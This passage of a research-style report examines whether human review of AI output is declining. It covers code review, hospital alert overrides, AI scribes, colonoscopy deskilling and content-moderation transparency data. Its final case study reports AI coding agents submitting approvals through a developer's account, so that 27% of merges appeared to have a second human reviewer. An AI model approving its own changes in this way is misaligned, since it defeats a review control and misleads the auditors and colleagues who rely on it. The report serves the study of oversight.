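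Bodkin and colleagues count a review when it comes from a human account other than the one that submitted the change. Some agents submit changes from their own accounts, while others use the developer's account. A developer's review of the agent's code therefore counts only with the first kind of agent. Switching tools could abruptly raise or lower a team's measured review rate, even if its developers read the code just as carefully as before.

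The rise in coverage that Agarwal and colleagues found includes reviews by the developer who asked for the change. They conclude that most of the rise came from developers reviewing changes that would previously have received no review, and that second reviewers became only modestly more common.

### Reading that leaves no record

All of these studies can count only what reviewers did on GitHub, which can limit their conclusions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines a snapshot of 33,596 agent-written pull requests from popular repositories. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% showed any human participation. The researchers caution that maintainers may have read many of the others without commenting. They also counted silent approvals as no review because their data did not distinguish the two.

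Even the rate of recorded review depends heavily on which projects are studied. Among repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, only 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones, almost the same share. The 61% figure alone is therefore not enough to show that developers scrutinize AI code less.

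About 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a command to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. This may help explain why AI code attracts more comments at the company that He and colleagues studied. A reviewer may tell an agent to try again after reading the code carefully, or only because an automatic test failed, so counting all such comments as scrutiny would overstate how closely people are checking.

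The amount of reading that goes unrecorded has probably changed over time, which makes trends in the logs harder to interpret. A developer may watch an agent work, correct it along the way and read the result before submitting it. This is a substantial review, but GitHub doesn't record it, and the finished pull request then needs fewer comments. If more developers now work this way, some review has moved to before submission, and review has weakened less than the logs suggest.

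The logs can also make review appear to improve when it hasn't. If a project starts requiring approval before every merge, merges without a recorded review might almost disappear, even if the only change is that developers who already read the code without recording it now also click a button. Such rules could explain part of the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found.

Silent approvals are the hardest to interpret because the record is the same whether the reviewer spent half an hour on the code or never opened it. They made up about half of the company's pull requests both before and after the surge in AI-written code. If reviewers used to read most of those changes and now read few of them, the company has lost far more review than the fall in written comments suggests, and its published percentages would not show the loss.

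## Hospital records: overridden alerts and AI drafts

When a doctor overrides a hospital alert, the record shows that the doctor went ahead but not whether they read the warning first. A silent approval leaves the same uncertainty. But hospital records cover much longer periods than the coding logs, in one case ten years, and researchers have often gone back to patients' charts to judge whether the doctor was right.

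### What counts as an override

Topaz, Seger and colleagues, in *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, describe three kinds of match that set off an allergy alert at two large Boston hospitals. The new drug may be on the patient's allergy list, belong to the same group as a listed drug, or belong to a different group that can cause reactions in the same people, as when a doctor orders the antibiotic cephalexin for a patient allergic to penicillin. Doctors at these hospitals who override an alert type their own reason.

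In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) studied a less intrusive system at a large hospital in Seoul. It shows a coloured message under the order while the doctor is typing, and the doctor can carry on without responding. The researchers therefore inferred overrides from what happened to the order. They counted an override when the doctor left the dose unchanged after a dose alert, or kept both drugs after an alert that they interact. For most other alerts, keeping the drug counted as an override.

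This definition counts an alert as overridden even if the doctor thought hard about it before keeping the order, and as accepted even if the doctor changed the dose for an unrelated reason. The Seoul doctors overrode 61.9% of alerts, well below the rates at most hospitals. Cha and colleagues credit the gentle design, but their counting method may also have lowered the rate.

These long records are an imperfect guide to AI because fixed rules produce the alerts in nearly all of them. Doctors learn to dismiss the alerts, since most are false alarms, whereas people reviewing a good AI learn to accept its suggestions because most are right. But both groups probably respond in similar ways to large volumes of messages that nearly always deserve the same answer. Fixed rules also make trends easier to study. An AI company may replace its model several times a year, but the Boston hospitals made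 only small additions to their rules over the decade, so changes in the rules are unlikely to explain much of the trend there.

### Ten years in Boston

Topaz and colleagues analysed the 611,192 most common inpatient allergy alerts from 2004 to 2013. Over that decade, the override rate rose from 83.3% to 87.6%, so the share of alerts doctors accepted fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%.

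Some of the rise may come from repeated alerts. Doctors overrode 77.4% of alerts the first time they appeared and 89.7% of repeats. Overriding a repeat is often sensible, because someone has already considered the same warning and the patient may have taken the drug since without harm. If repeats became more common over the decade, the overall override rate would rise even if doctors treated first alerts and repeats as before. But to explain the whole increase, repeats would have had to grow from about 48% of alerts to 83%. That would be a very large shift, so repetition probably explains only part of the rise.

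The growth in opioid prescribing explains even less. Opioids caused 39% of allergy alerts at one of the hospitals in 2002 and 48% of the alerts in the ten-year study. Doctors overrode opioid alerts only about 5 percentage points more often than other alerts. Even if the opioid share had grown by 20 points, the overall override rate would have risen by only about 1 point.

Doctors still distinguished between some alerts. They overrode 74.6% of alerts when the drug exactly matched the allergy and 89.1% when it only belonged to the same group. The gap was wider for some drugs. When a patient was allergic to Percocet, a painkiller that contains oxycodone, doctors overrode 37% of alerts about a drug with the same ingredients but nearly 95% of alerts about hydromorphone, a related opioid.

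This distinction had almost vanished in the Alabama records from 2023, where Masud and colleagues report that prescribers overrode 98.7% of exact matches and between 98.7% and 99.0% of the looser ones. The contrast with the earlier records shows why the gap between strong and weak alerts is worth tracking alongside the override rate, since a doctor who overrides 87% of alerts but treats strong ones differently is still reviewing them. It doesn't show that doctors in general became less discriminating between 2013 and 2023, because the records come from different hospitals with different software.

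Among exact matches in Boston, doctors overrode 74.1% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 75.1% of the rest. Severity may have made so little difference because allergy lists are often wrong.

The reasons that doctors typed partly support this explanation. At the one hospital with usable data, 50.9% of the reasons were that the patient had already tolerated the drug, but 30.9% fell into a miscellaneous group that included single letters such as "a" and "D". Doctors in Alabama choose from a list instead, and some told Masud and colleagues that they expect the alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. A required reason therefore doesn't prove that a doctor thought about the alert.

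Overrides also rose outside Boston. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006. The 2001 rate is based on only 105 alerts, so the true rise could be much smaller or larger than 12.6 percentage points.

### Eighteen months in Seoul

The Seoul study is better suited to detecting change in individual doctors. Cha and colleagues followed 993 doctors and 2.7 million alerts from July 2016 to December 2017, soon after the hospital introduced the system. They included only doctors who wrote orders every month, so staff turnover can't explain the result.

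Override rates began to rise at about month 12. The average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rate rose by 1.5 points or more for at least three-quarters of doctors, and the increase appeared in outpatient clinics, wards and the emergency department.

Cha and colleagues suggest that a year of use may have made doctors both familiar with the system and tired of it. The timing is a slight problem for this explanation, because habituation should begin with the first alerts rather than after a year. All the doctors also reached month 12 on the same date, so the data can't separate the effect of a year's use from that of anything else that changed at the hospital in mid-2017. In the pull request study, reviewers gained experience at different speeds, which allowed a rough attempt to separate the effect of experience from that of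 calendar time.

The volume of alerts also increased after the first year. Doctors who received more alerts had larger increases in overrides, and trainees' override rates rose more than professors'. Overload explains this pattern at least as well as habituation does. The software supplier also updated the rules every month, and Cha and colleagues did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate, so the later alerts may have been less useful.

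### Familiar alerts and crowded visits

The clearest evidence that responses decline with exposure comes from the trial-recruitment alerts, which were unrelated to safety. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) followed 178 physicians randomly assigned to receive these alerts. The response rate fell by 2.7% with each successive period but was still between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks.

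Health Data Management's *Study*, a trade news report, adds that each period lasted two weeks. (Ancker and colleagues describe the decline as weekly, but a weekly fall of 2.7% from the initial 50% would have left a response rate of about 19%, far below what the physicians actually managed.)

Referrals to the trial fell much faster, from about 33% to 9%. If both rates are shares of all alerts, about two in three responses led to a referral at the start and only one in four at the end. Physicians may have run out of suitable patients to refer, or begun answering the alert just to get rid of it. Tracking only responses would have made the alerts seem much more effective than they were.

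Ancker and colleagues found more sign of overload than of habituation in New York records of about 1.3 million reminders, on care such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 10% less likely to accept reminders for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats, and 30% less likely for each additional reminder per visit. The second drop is large enough that adding reminders could reduce the total number accepted. If a clinician sees 3 reminders per visit, close to the study's median, and accepts 20% of them, that is 0.6 per visit. With 5 reminders, acceptance would fall to about 10%, or 0.5 per visit. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the lower acceptance, which a comparison between clinicians can't prove.

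The researchers tracked six newly launched reminders for signs of habituation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65, and the researchers point out that patients who came in late in the season had often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

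This is weaker evidence against habituation than it seems. The typical clinician in the study received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so even a new reminder came in a very familiar format. Clinicians who had already stopped reading reminders would ignore a new one from its first day, and acceptance would stay flat. The researchers tested whether clinicians tire of a particular message, but clinicians may already have tired of the format. Drug alerts could not have revealed a decline either, because the median clinician accepted almost none of them.

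Clinicians also seem to have stuck to their earlier decisions. They overrode 87.9% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient that year if they had overridden it the first time, but only 51.9% if they had accepted it. Much of what looks like fatigue with repeated alerts could therefore be clinicians standing by their earlier decisions, which a hospital can fix by not showing the same reminder again.

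### When the doctor was right to override

To find out whether doctors are ignoring good warnings, researchers have pharmacists or physicians read a sample of patient charts and decide whether each override was appropriate. Raters usually agree well. Poly and colleagues report that the share of overrides judged appropriate varies widely by type of alert. For example, it ranges from 14.3% to 57% for alerts about drugs that are risky for older people, and from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts.

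Their review includes Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient prescribing, which shows how misleading the override rate can be. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts about equally often, but raters approved of 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones.

The last two columns of the table follow from the first two, assuming an inappropriate override means the doctor dismissed a justified alert. The final column is an upper limit because it also assumes that every alert the doctors accepted was justified.

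| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Justified alerts dismissed, per 100 alerts | Justified alerts heeded, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 | 93% |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 | 78% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 | 43% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 | 24% |

Allergy and kidney alerts had similar override rates, but doctors dismissed about eleven times as many justified kidney alerts as justified allergy alerts. A manager who looked only at override rates would miss this difference. The problem was nearly as bad for interaction alerts, although their override rate was lower than either of the others. The allergy alerts mostly needed better rules, while the kidney and interaction alerts needed more attention from doctors, or at least a clearer explanation of why they mattered.

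A high share of appropriate overrides doesn't prove that doctors are reading the alerts. If 92% of alerts are false alarms, a doctor who overrides every alert without looking will be right 92% of the time. To assess the doctor, raters would also have to examine the accepted alerts and calculate what share of all justified alerts the doctor accepted.

Removing bad alerts can lower the override rate without any change in how people review. Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Simpao and colleagues in which a children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts and its pharmacists' override rate dropped from 93% to 86%. If the pharmacists had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital retired 50 that they always overrode, they would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without treating any alert differently.

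Overriding allergy alerts seems to do little harm on average. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* found only one outcome study, which reported that the overrides rarely led to harm. But Masud and colleagues cite evidence that inappropriate overrides raise the risk of harm from a drug about sixfold. Both can be true if nearly all allergy overrides are appropriate. None of these chart reviews shows how the share of appropriate overrides changed over a decade, so it is unclear whether Boston's rising override rate reflects worse alerts or less careful doctors.

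### Chest X-ray readers over ten sessions

Hospitals have used AI for a much shorter time, and few researchers have followed the same clinicians as they review its output. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, did so at two sites in Britain's National Health Service. Four readers at each site judged the findings of commercial AI systems on old chest X-rays. Each reader saw 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months, and either accepted everything the AI had found or rejected it and gave a reason.

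The researchers modelled how the log-odds of acceptance changed from session to session. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting. The percentages in the table are their results converted back into acceptance rates.

| | Change in log-odds per session | 95% confidence interval | Acceptance in session 1 | Acceptance in session 10 |
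|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | −0.010 | −0.066 to 0.046 | 72% | 70% |
| Site 2 | +0.074 | 0.012 to 0.137 | 71% | 83% |

The rise at the second site is unlikely to be pure chance (*p* = 0.020). It also can't come from an improving AI, which is the main alternative explanation for the rising approvals of agents' pull requests. Neither company updated its system during the study, and the X-rays were a random sample from a fixed collection.

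But the readers may have become better at judging when to trust the AI. Nobody checked the AI's findings against a correct diagnosis, whereas in the mammography experiment the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong. Luis and colleagues say in their abstract that the rise suggests growing automation bias, but later acknowledge that their design can't distinguish automation bias from well-founded trust.

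The rise may also depend heavily on one or two readers. Over time, one reader at the second site accepted more of the AI's output, another accepted less, and the other two showed no sustained trend. The statistical model let readers start at different levels but assumed they all changed at the same rate, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. When the researchers plotted each reader on a control chart, a graph with limits marking the range of ordinary variation, none of the eight crossed those limits.

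The sites may not have differed by much, since the confidence interval for the first includes a rise of about 7 percentage points. If they did differ, complacency theory could explain why. It predicts less careful checking among people who have other things to do, and the readers at the second site were junior doctors who fitted the task around clinical work and on-call shifts. Those at the first were mostly experienced radiographers who worked in dedicated sessions.

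The exercise was a simulation, so carelessly accepting an AI suggestion could not hurt a patient. Some of the researchers also work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform and has an interest in showing that such monitoring finds something.

### Editing an AI's draft

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Unlike an alert, a draft can be partly accepted, so a hospital can measure how much of it the doctor changed.

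*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at a Californian health system in 2024, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The scribe's vendor could supply editing data for 960 of them. In those notes, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%.

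Physicians also rated the quality of 356 drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, real but misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%, and errors that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected in 5.3%. If the unedited notes contained such serious errors as often as the rest, about 0.8% of all notes, or roughly 60 during the pilot, would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. The true number could be much lower if physicians left drafts unedited because they had read them and found nothing wrong.

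The share of words changed is a poor measure of whether the physician caught the errors that matter. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another gave the wrong dose of a medicine. Correcting either error takes only a few words, and a physician could rewrite a third of a note for style and still miss it.

Many edits seem to do something other than correct errors. The raters had no concerns about 68% of the drafts, but physicians left only 14.9% unedited. If the two samples are comparable, at least half of all drafts contained no error worth reporting, but physicians edited them anyway.

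Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, asked 30 clinicians at another Californian health system why they edit AI drafts. Seventeen mentioned factual accuracy. For example, one draft gave a patient their spouse's transplant history. More mentioned billing and legal requirements (25) or making the note shorter and more professional (26). Several added words like "likely" where the AI had stated a suspected diagnosis as certain.

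O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, cite a study of notes produced with speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. They also report that omissions are especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. Omissions are even harder to notice if the doctor reads the draft hours later, when their memory of the conversation has faded.

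The two-month pilot was too short to show how editing changes as physicians get used to a scribe, and Taylor and colleagues report only totals. O'Kane and colleagues reviewed 57 studies published by the end of 2025 and found that researchers seldom measure the work of editing.

A falling edit rate over a longer period would be hard to interpret because the vendor might have improved the drafts or adapted them to each specialty, and physicians can change how they talk. One clinician told Guo and colleagues that the scribe records a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician says aloud that the tests are meant to confirm it. A clinician who learns to say so will have less to edit, and will have done part of the review during the consultation. Tracking only edits that correct a fact would exclude stylistic changes, but better drafts would still lower the rate.

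### Colonoscopy without the AI

If relying on AI erodes a reviewer's skill, the reviewer should do worse when the AI is switched off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested this at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The centres then switched it on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors continued to work both with and without it.

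The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most. They think the doctors' behaviour really changed, because the drop was so large and appeared among most of the doctors and at several centres.

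The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than in the first period.

Workload is a more serious problem. The same doctors performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. That is a 74% increase, even though the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived. Doctors who were that much busier may have examined each patient less thoroughly, with or without AI.

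Three months also seems too short for someone with decades of practice to forget how to recognise a polyp. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marker and searched the screen less actively when the AI was off. If so, the change is closer to complacency than lost skill and might reverse quickly if a centre stopped using the AI, though the study did not test this.

The decline may have involved mostly less dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, averaged 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. But these were rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate decline.

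Patients aren't necessarily worse off when the AI is on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. The concern for human review is the polyps that the AI doesn't mark, which doctors have to find unaided. A direct test would compare how many of these polyps doctors find in their first weeks with the AI and a year later. To rule out workload as the cause of any decline, it would also need a group of doctors who became equally busy but never used the AI.

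## Content moderation: what platforms' figures show about human checks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large social media platforms to report twice a year on how much content they removed, how accurate their automated systems are, how many moderators they have and how often they reversed a decision after a complaint. These figures mostly cover the machine's decisions and the final outcome, and leave out what the moderator did in between, so they give limited evidence of whether moderators have stopped checking the AI's flags.

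### From upload to appeal

On TikTok, an automated system usually checks a new video before anyone but the uploader can see it. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report* (2023) explains that the system removes the clearest violations by itself and passes doubtful ones to a moderator. It can also point the moderator to a suspicious detail, such as an extremist group's emblem in one frame. This saves time but may draw the moderator's attention away from the rest of the video, much as the breast-screening readers overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked. Moderators also receive videos that users report or that become popular. Users can appeal when TikTok removes their content, and a moderator may decide the appeal.

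If a moderator confirms a wrong flag, an acceptable post comes down (an escaped error), and if the moderator rejects a correct flag, a harmful post stays up (a false objection).

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2025, excluding ads and Marketplace listings, and that 81% of these removals were automated. The share was 99% for spam, but only 15% for bullying and harassment and 11% for violence and incitement. People therefore mainly judge content whose meaning depends on context. Spam made up almost half of the removals, and without it the automated share drops to 66%, so a surge in spam could make human review seem to be disappearing.

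The other 4.5 million removals don't measure review of AI suggestions alone, because Facebook's moderators handle both posts that the AI selected and posts that users reported.

### What the public records leave out

Platforms must also send a statement of reasons to the public DSA Transparency Database each time they restrict someone's content or account. *Automated Transparency* (2024) points out that outsiders had previously seen mostly totals covering six months or more. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement format has 35 fields, including whether software found the content and whether software made the decision.

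A platform submits a statement only when it restricts something, so even a perfect database would omit the flags that moderators examined and rejected. Without those, nobody could calculate an acceptance rate. The database must also exclude personal data, so researchers cannot use it to follow one moderator over time, as Yu and colleagues followed reviewers on GitHub.

The database also doesn't always match the platforms' own reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements from eight platforms with those platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its rules, but submitted only about 170,000 matching statements. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation,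 yet marked none of their statements as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already described this second mismatch in earlier data.

Pinterest's records are inconsistent about whether people took part in moderation decisions at all. In its statements, Pinterest classified 99% of decisions as partly automated, which suggests that a person was involved, but in its report it classified a very high share as solely automated. Anyone tracking the decline of human review could reach opposite conclusions depending on which source they used.

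The reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined were the first to follow a common EU template. The template includes three measures for each automated system. Accuracy is the share of its decisions that are correct, precision is the share of its removals that are correct, and recall is the share of all violations that it catches. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. Both figures can be true. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a system that misses half of those posts still classifies about 99.95% of all posts correctly.

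Other platforms seem to have calculated different things under the same names. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads. TikTok reported a recall of 93.8%, the same figure as the share of its removals that it made automatically. It probably reported that share in place of recall, which leaves out every violation that neither the machine nor a moderator found.

Even correct figures would measure the machine's performance, not the reviewers'. They could also improve because review got worse. If a platform counts an automated decision as correct whenever a moderator agrees with it, moderators who approve decisions without checking them will make the machine look more accurate.

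Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) lists other files in the template, on subjects such as appeals, automated systems and staff, but none on how often moderators agree with the AI. The DSA reports and the database therefore contain no series that would show moderators' agreement rising or falling.

### TikTok from 2023 to 2026

TikTok's figures changed a lot over three years, and its reports are hard to compare with one another. The figures for 2023 come from TikTok's first two reports. For early 2024, the automated share comes from TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2024) and the number of moderators from Euronews (2024). The last two rows use figures from the trade news site Social Media Today. Removals are converted to monthly averages in every row.

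| Period | Removals per month | Automated share | Moderators for the EU | Difference in what TikTok counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4.0 million | 45% | 6,125 | |
| October to December 2023 | 4.3 million | 49% | 6,287 | |
| January to June 2024 | 3.7 million | 80% | 6,354 | Automated share is for videos only |
| July to December 2025 | 18.7 million | 93.8% | 3,674 | Comments included for the first time |
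| January to June 2026 | 17.3 million | 94.1% | 3,738 | |

Some of the rise in automation must be real, but the series does not show how much. In announcing the 80% figure, TikTok compared it with 62% a year earlier, although its own reports for late 2023 give 45% and 49% for all content. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the total for late 2025 included comments for the first time. If software handles nearly all comments, adding them would raise the automated share without any change in how TikTok treated videos.

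Non-automatic removals per moderator fell from about 350 a month in late 2023 to about 270 by early 2026, so the staff cuts don't prove that each moderator had more to do. But moderators also reject flags and handle appeals, and if automation now handles the easy cases, the remaining ones probably take longer.

That change in the mix of cases would distort the acceptance rate even if TikTok published it. Suppose a moderator receives 100 flags, of which 60 are obvious violations and 40 are doubtful. Half of the doubtful flags are wrong. The moderator confirms all 60 obvious flags, 18 of the 20 correct doubtful ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, for an acceptance rate of 88%. The platform then starts to remove the obvious violations automatically. The same moderator, judging just as carefully, now confirms 28 of the 40 remaining flags, or 70%, and seems to have become more independent. If the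 moderator also grew careless and confirmed 17 of the 20 wrong flags instead of 10, the acceptance rate would be about 88% again, the same as before the change.

TikTok's published error rate has the same weakness. It fell from about 6% in September 2023 to 1.4% in the following three months, but TikTok had changed the definition in between. The first figure covered automated removals, while the second also covered restrictions, such as limits on who can see a video. Restrictions were far more common than removals, so including them made the denominator much bigger.

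A rough calculation suggests that this explains most of the fall. TikTok reinstated 267,140 items in September and 945,095 in the next three months. Reinstatements rose from 6.7% to 7.4% of removals, and fell from 1.5% to 1.3% of removals and restrictions combined. Neither comparison shows anything close to a fourfold improvement. TikTok warns that some reinstatements follow appeals against decisions from earlier periods, but that could hardly hide an improvement that large.

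The definition appears to have changed again after TikTok reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025 in *Digital Services Act* (2025). Six months later, its report under the new template gave an accuracy of 91.8% and a precision of 97.6%. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 99.2%, so the difference is not evidence of a sudden collapse in accuracy.

### Reversals on appeal

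Reversals on appeal are the closest these reports come to a check on moderators. If moderators confirm more wrong flags, they remove more acceptable posts, and more appeals should succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million appealed decisions, 30% of which the platforms reversed. TikTok's ratio of reinstatements to appeals in late 2023 was about twice as high, at 59%.

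TikTok's figures for September 2023 allow a rough estimate of how often human decisions were overturned. If the 6% error rate refers to all automated removals, about 109,000 of the reinstatements reversed automated decisions. The other 158,000 would be about 7% of the 2.2 million removals that were not automated, so decisions involving people would have been overturned on appeal about as often as automated ones. The estimate is shaky because some of the reinstatements concerned access to livestreaming and many of the removals began with a user's report instead of an AI flag. It also can't be repeated for later months, because the error rate no longer covers removals alone.

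Most people never appeal, so the 7% would also underestimate moderators' mistakes. Both of TikTok's 2023 reports list about 12 appeals for every 100 removals. People who appeal are probably more likely than average to have a good case, which would explain how more than half of appeals could succeed even if most removals were correct.

The number of appeals also depends on how easy appealing is. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a complaint about TikTok that vague explanations keep users from challenging decisions effectively. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's process for challenging decisions does not comply with the DSA. A clearer appeal form could increase the number of reversals even if moderators made no more mistakes.

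A constant reversal rate can hide a serious decline in human review. Suppose moderators remove 1,000 posts, 40 of them wrongly. Half of the 40 people affected appeal, and the second reviewer recognises the mistake in 90% of those cases, so the platform reinstates 18 posts. A year later, moderators remove another 1,000 posts, 80 of them wrongly. Only 30% of the people affected appeal, and the second reviewer recognises the mistake in 75% of those cases. The platform again reinstates 18 posts, although the number of mistakes has doubled.

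In this example the second reviewer also became less careful. This is especially likely if they see the first decision, which could influence them just as the machine's flag influenced the first moderator. If everyone upheld the machine's flag, reversals would drop to zero and the published accuracy would be perfect. Second reviewers can work without seeing the first decision, a method that later matters for monitoring.

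Even an independent second opinion can be wrong. *Venire* (Koshy, 2024) cites evidence that moderators of online communities disagree with one another at "modest, but concerning rates". Some reversals will therefore come from close cases on which two careful people differ. Without knowing how often moderators disagree when there is no AI flag, an observer can't tell how many reversals are due to carelessness.

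### Posts that stay up

Harmful posts that a moderator wrongly left up don't appear in appeals by the people who posted them, since those people have no reason to complain. Only someone who reported the post is likely to appeal. In late 2023, TikTok received 221,090 appeals from people who had reported content and removed 12,976 items as a result. These appeals therefore succeeded about 6% of the time, compared with 59% for appeals by people whose own content or livestreaming access was at stake.

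Rulings by Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body, suggest that moderators often leave up posts that they should remove. The Centre reviews platforms' decisions to leave content up as well as decisions to remove it, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026, it overturned 70% of the decisions it reviewed to leave up reported hate speech, and 83% of such decisions by TikTok, according to the news report *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*.

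The two sets of figures come from different years, and the Centre sees only cases that someone pursued outside the platform, so we can't infer that TikTok leaves up 83% of hate speech. But the gap is wide enough to make a low internal reversal rate poor evidence that the original decisions were right. Many of the posts may also have stayed up because no AI flagged them, which would be a failure of the AI rather than the reviewer.

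Percentages from outside bodies also depend heavily on which cases are counted. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), its announcement for the second half of 2024, lists 59 closed disputes. The outside body disagreed with TikTok in 17, agreed in 13 and closed the other 29 without a formal decision. TikTok lost 57% of the cases that ended in a decision, but 29% of all closed cases.

### How a flag affects the moderator

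The platforms' figures can't show whether moderators follow wrong flags. Testing that would require giving the same posts to some moderators with a wrong AI verdict and to others with none, then comparing their decisions and decision times. The radiologists' results with wrong AI suggestions give reason to worry. But moderators work through a queue all day and may learn which kinds of flag are unreliable. It is hard to guess how much that would help, and a single-session experiment could not show what happens after months in the job.

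Some designs take the person out of individual decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) proposes that moderators write rules for when to trust a model, so they no longer have to check each post that a rule covers. This could be a better use of their attention than confirming hundreds of obvious flags. But a rule that was sensible when the moderator wrote it may stop being so if the model changes or users find ways around it. Allow-rules in coding tools have a similar weakness.

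Newer AI systems may also remove one of the remaining independent checks. Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has begun using more advanced AI to enforce its rules and is also using AI to help measure how common violating content is. If the enforcement and measurement systems miss the same violations, the estimate will omit them and enforcement will seem more complete than it is.

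### The figures a platform would need to publish

To show whether moderators still check the AI's flags, a platform would first need to publish how many flags it sends them each month and how many they confirm and reject, broken down by the model's confidence. Without that breakdown, a change in the threshold for automatic removal could look like a change in how moderators review flags, as in the example with 100 flags. The platform would also need to publish when it changed the model, the threshold or its rules.

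The platform would then need experienced people to rejudge a random sample of both confirmed and rejected flags, without seeing the earlier verdicts, to measure the catch rate and the false objection rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%, it would need about 390 wrong flags from each period. If 5% of flags are wrong, that means auditing about 7,800 flags each time. TikTok's moderators remove roughly a million items a month, so a platform of that size could audit that many.

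Finally, the platform should follow moderators who started in the same quarter for at least a year, and publish the same rates for them, along with their median time per flag. As with planted errors, comparing them with newcomers would help show whether exposure to the AI caused any decline. An average across all moderators would not help show this, particularly at a company that has cut its moderation staff by about 40% in two years.

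## Case reports and interviews

Review logs record which account approved a change, overrode an alert or confirmed a flag, but they can't show whether the account's owner made the decision, what that person read or why they let something through. Learning these things requires examining a single organisation closely or asking the reviewers.

### Approvals that an agent submitted

Bashi AI is a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. In autumn 2026 it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company controls changes to its systems. It wanted to show that a second person had approved every change to its product. Its technical lead, Adam Manji, was running many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account.

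In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October, most of them at least partly the work of agents. From 3 October, GitHub blocked any merge into the main codebase unless an account other than the author's had approved it and the automatic tests had passed. In the next two weeks, the company made 263 such merges, not counting routine updates by a bot, and all of them met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account, which GitHub recorded as an ordinary approval by Manji. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also carried an agent's marker, so agents had worked on both the change and its approval, even though it looked like one colleague checking another's work.

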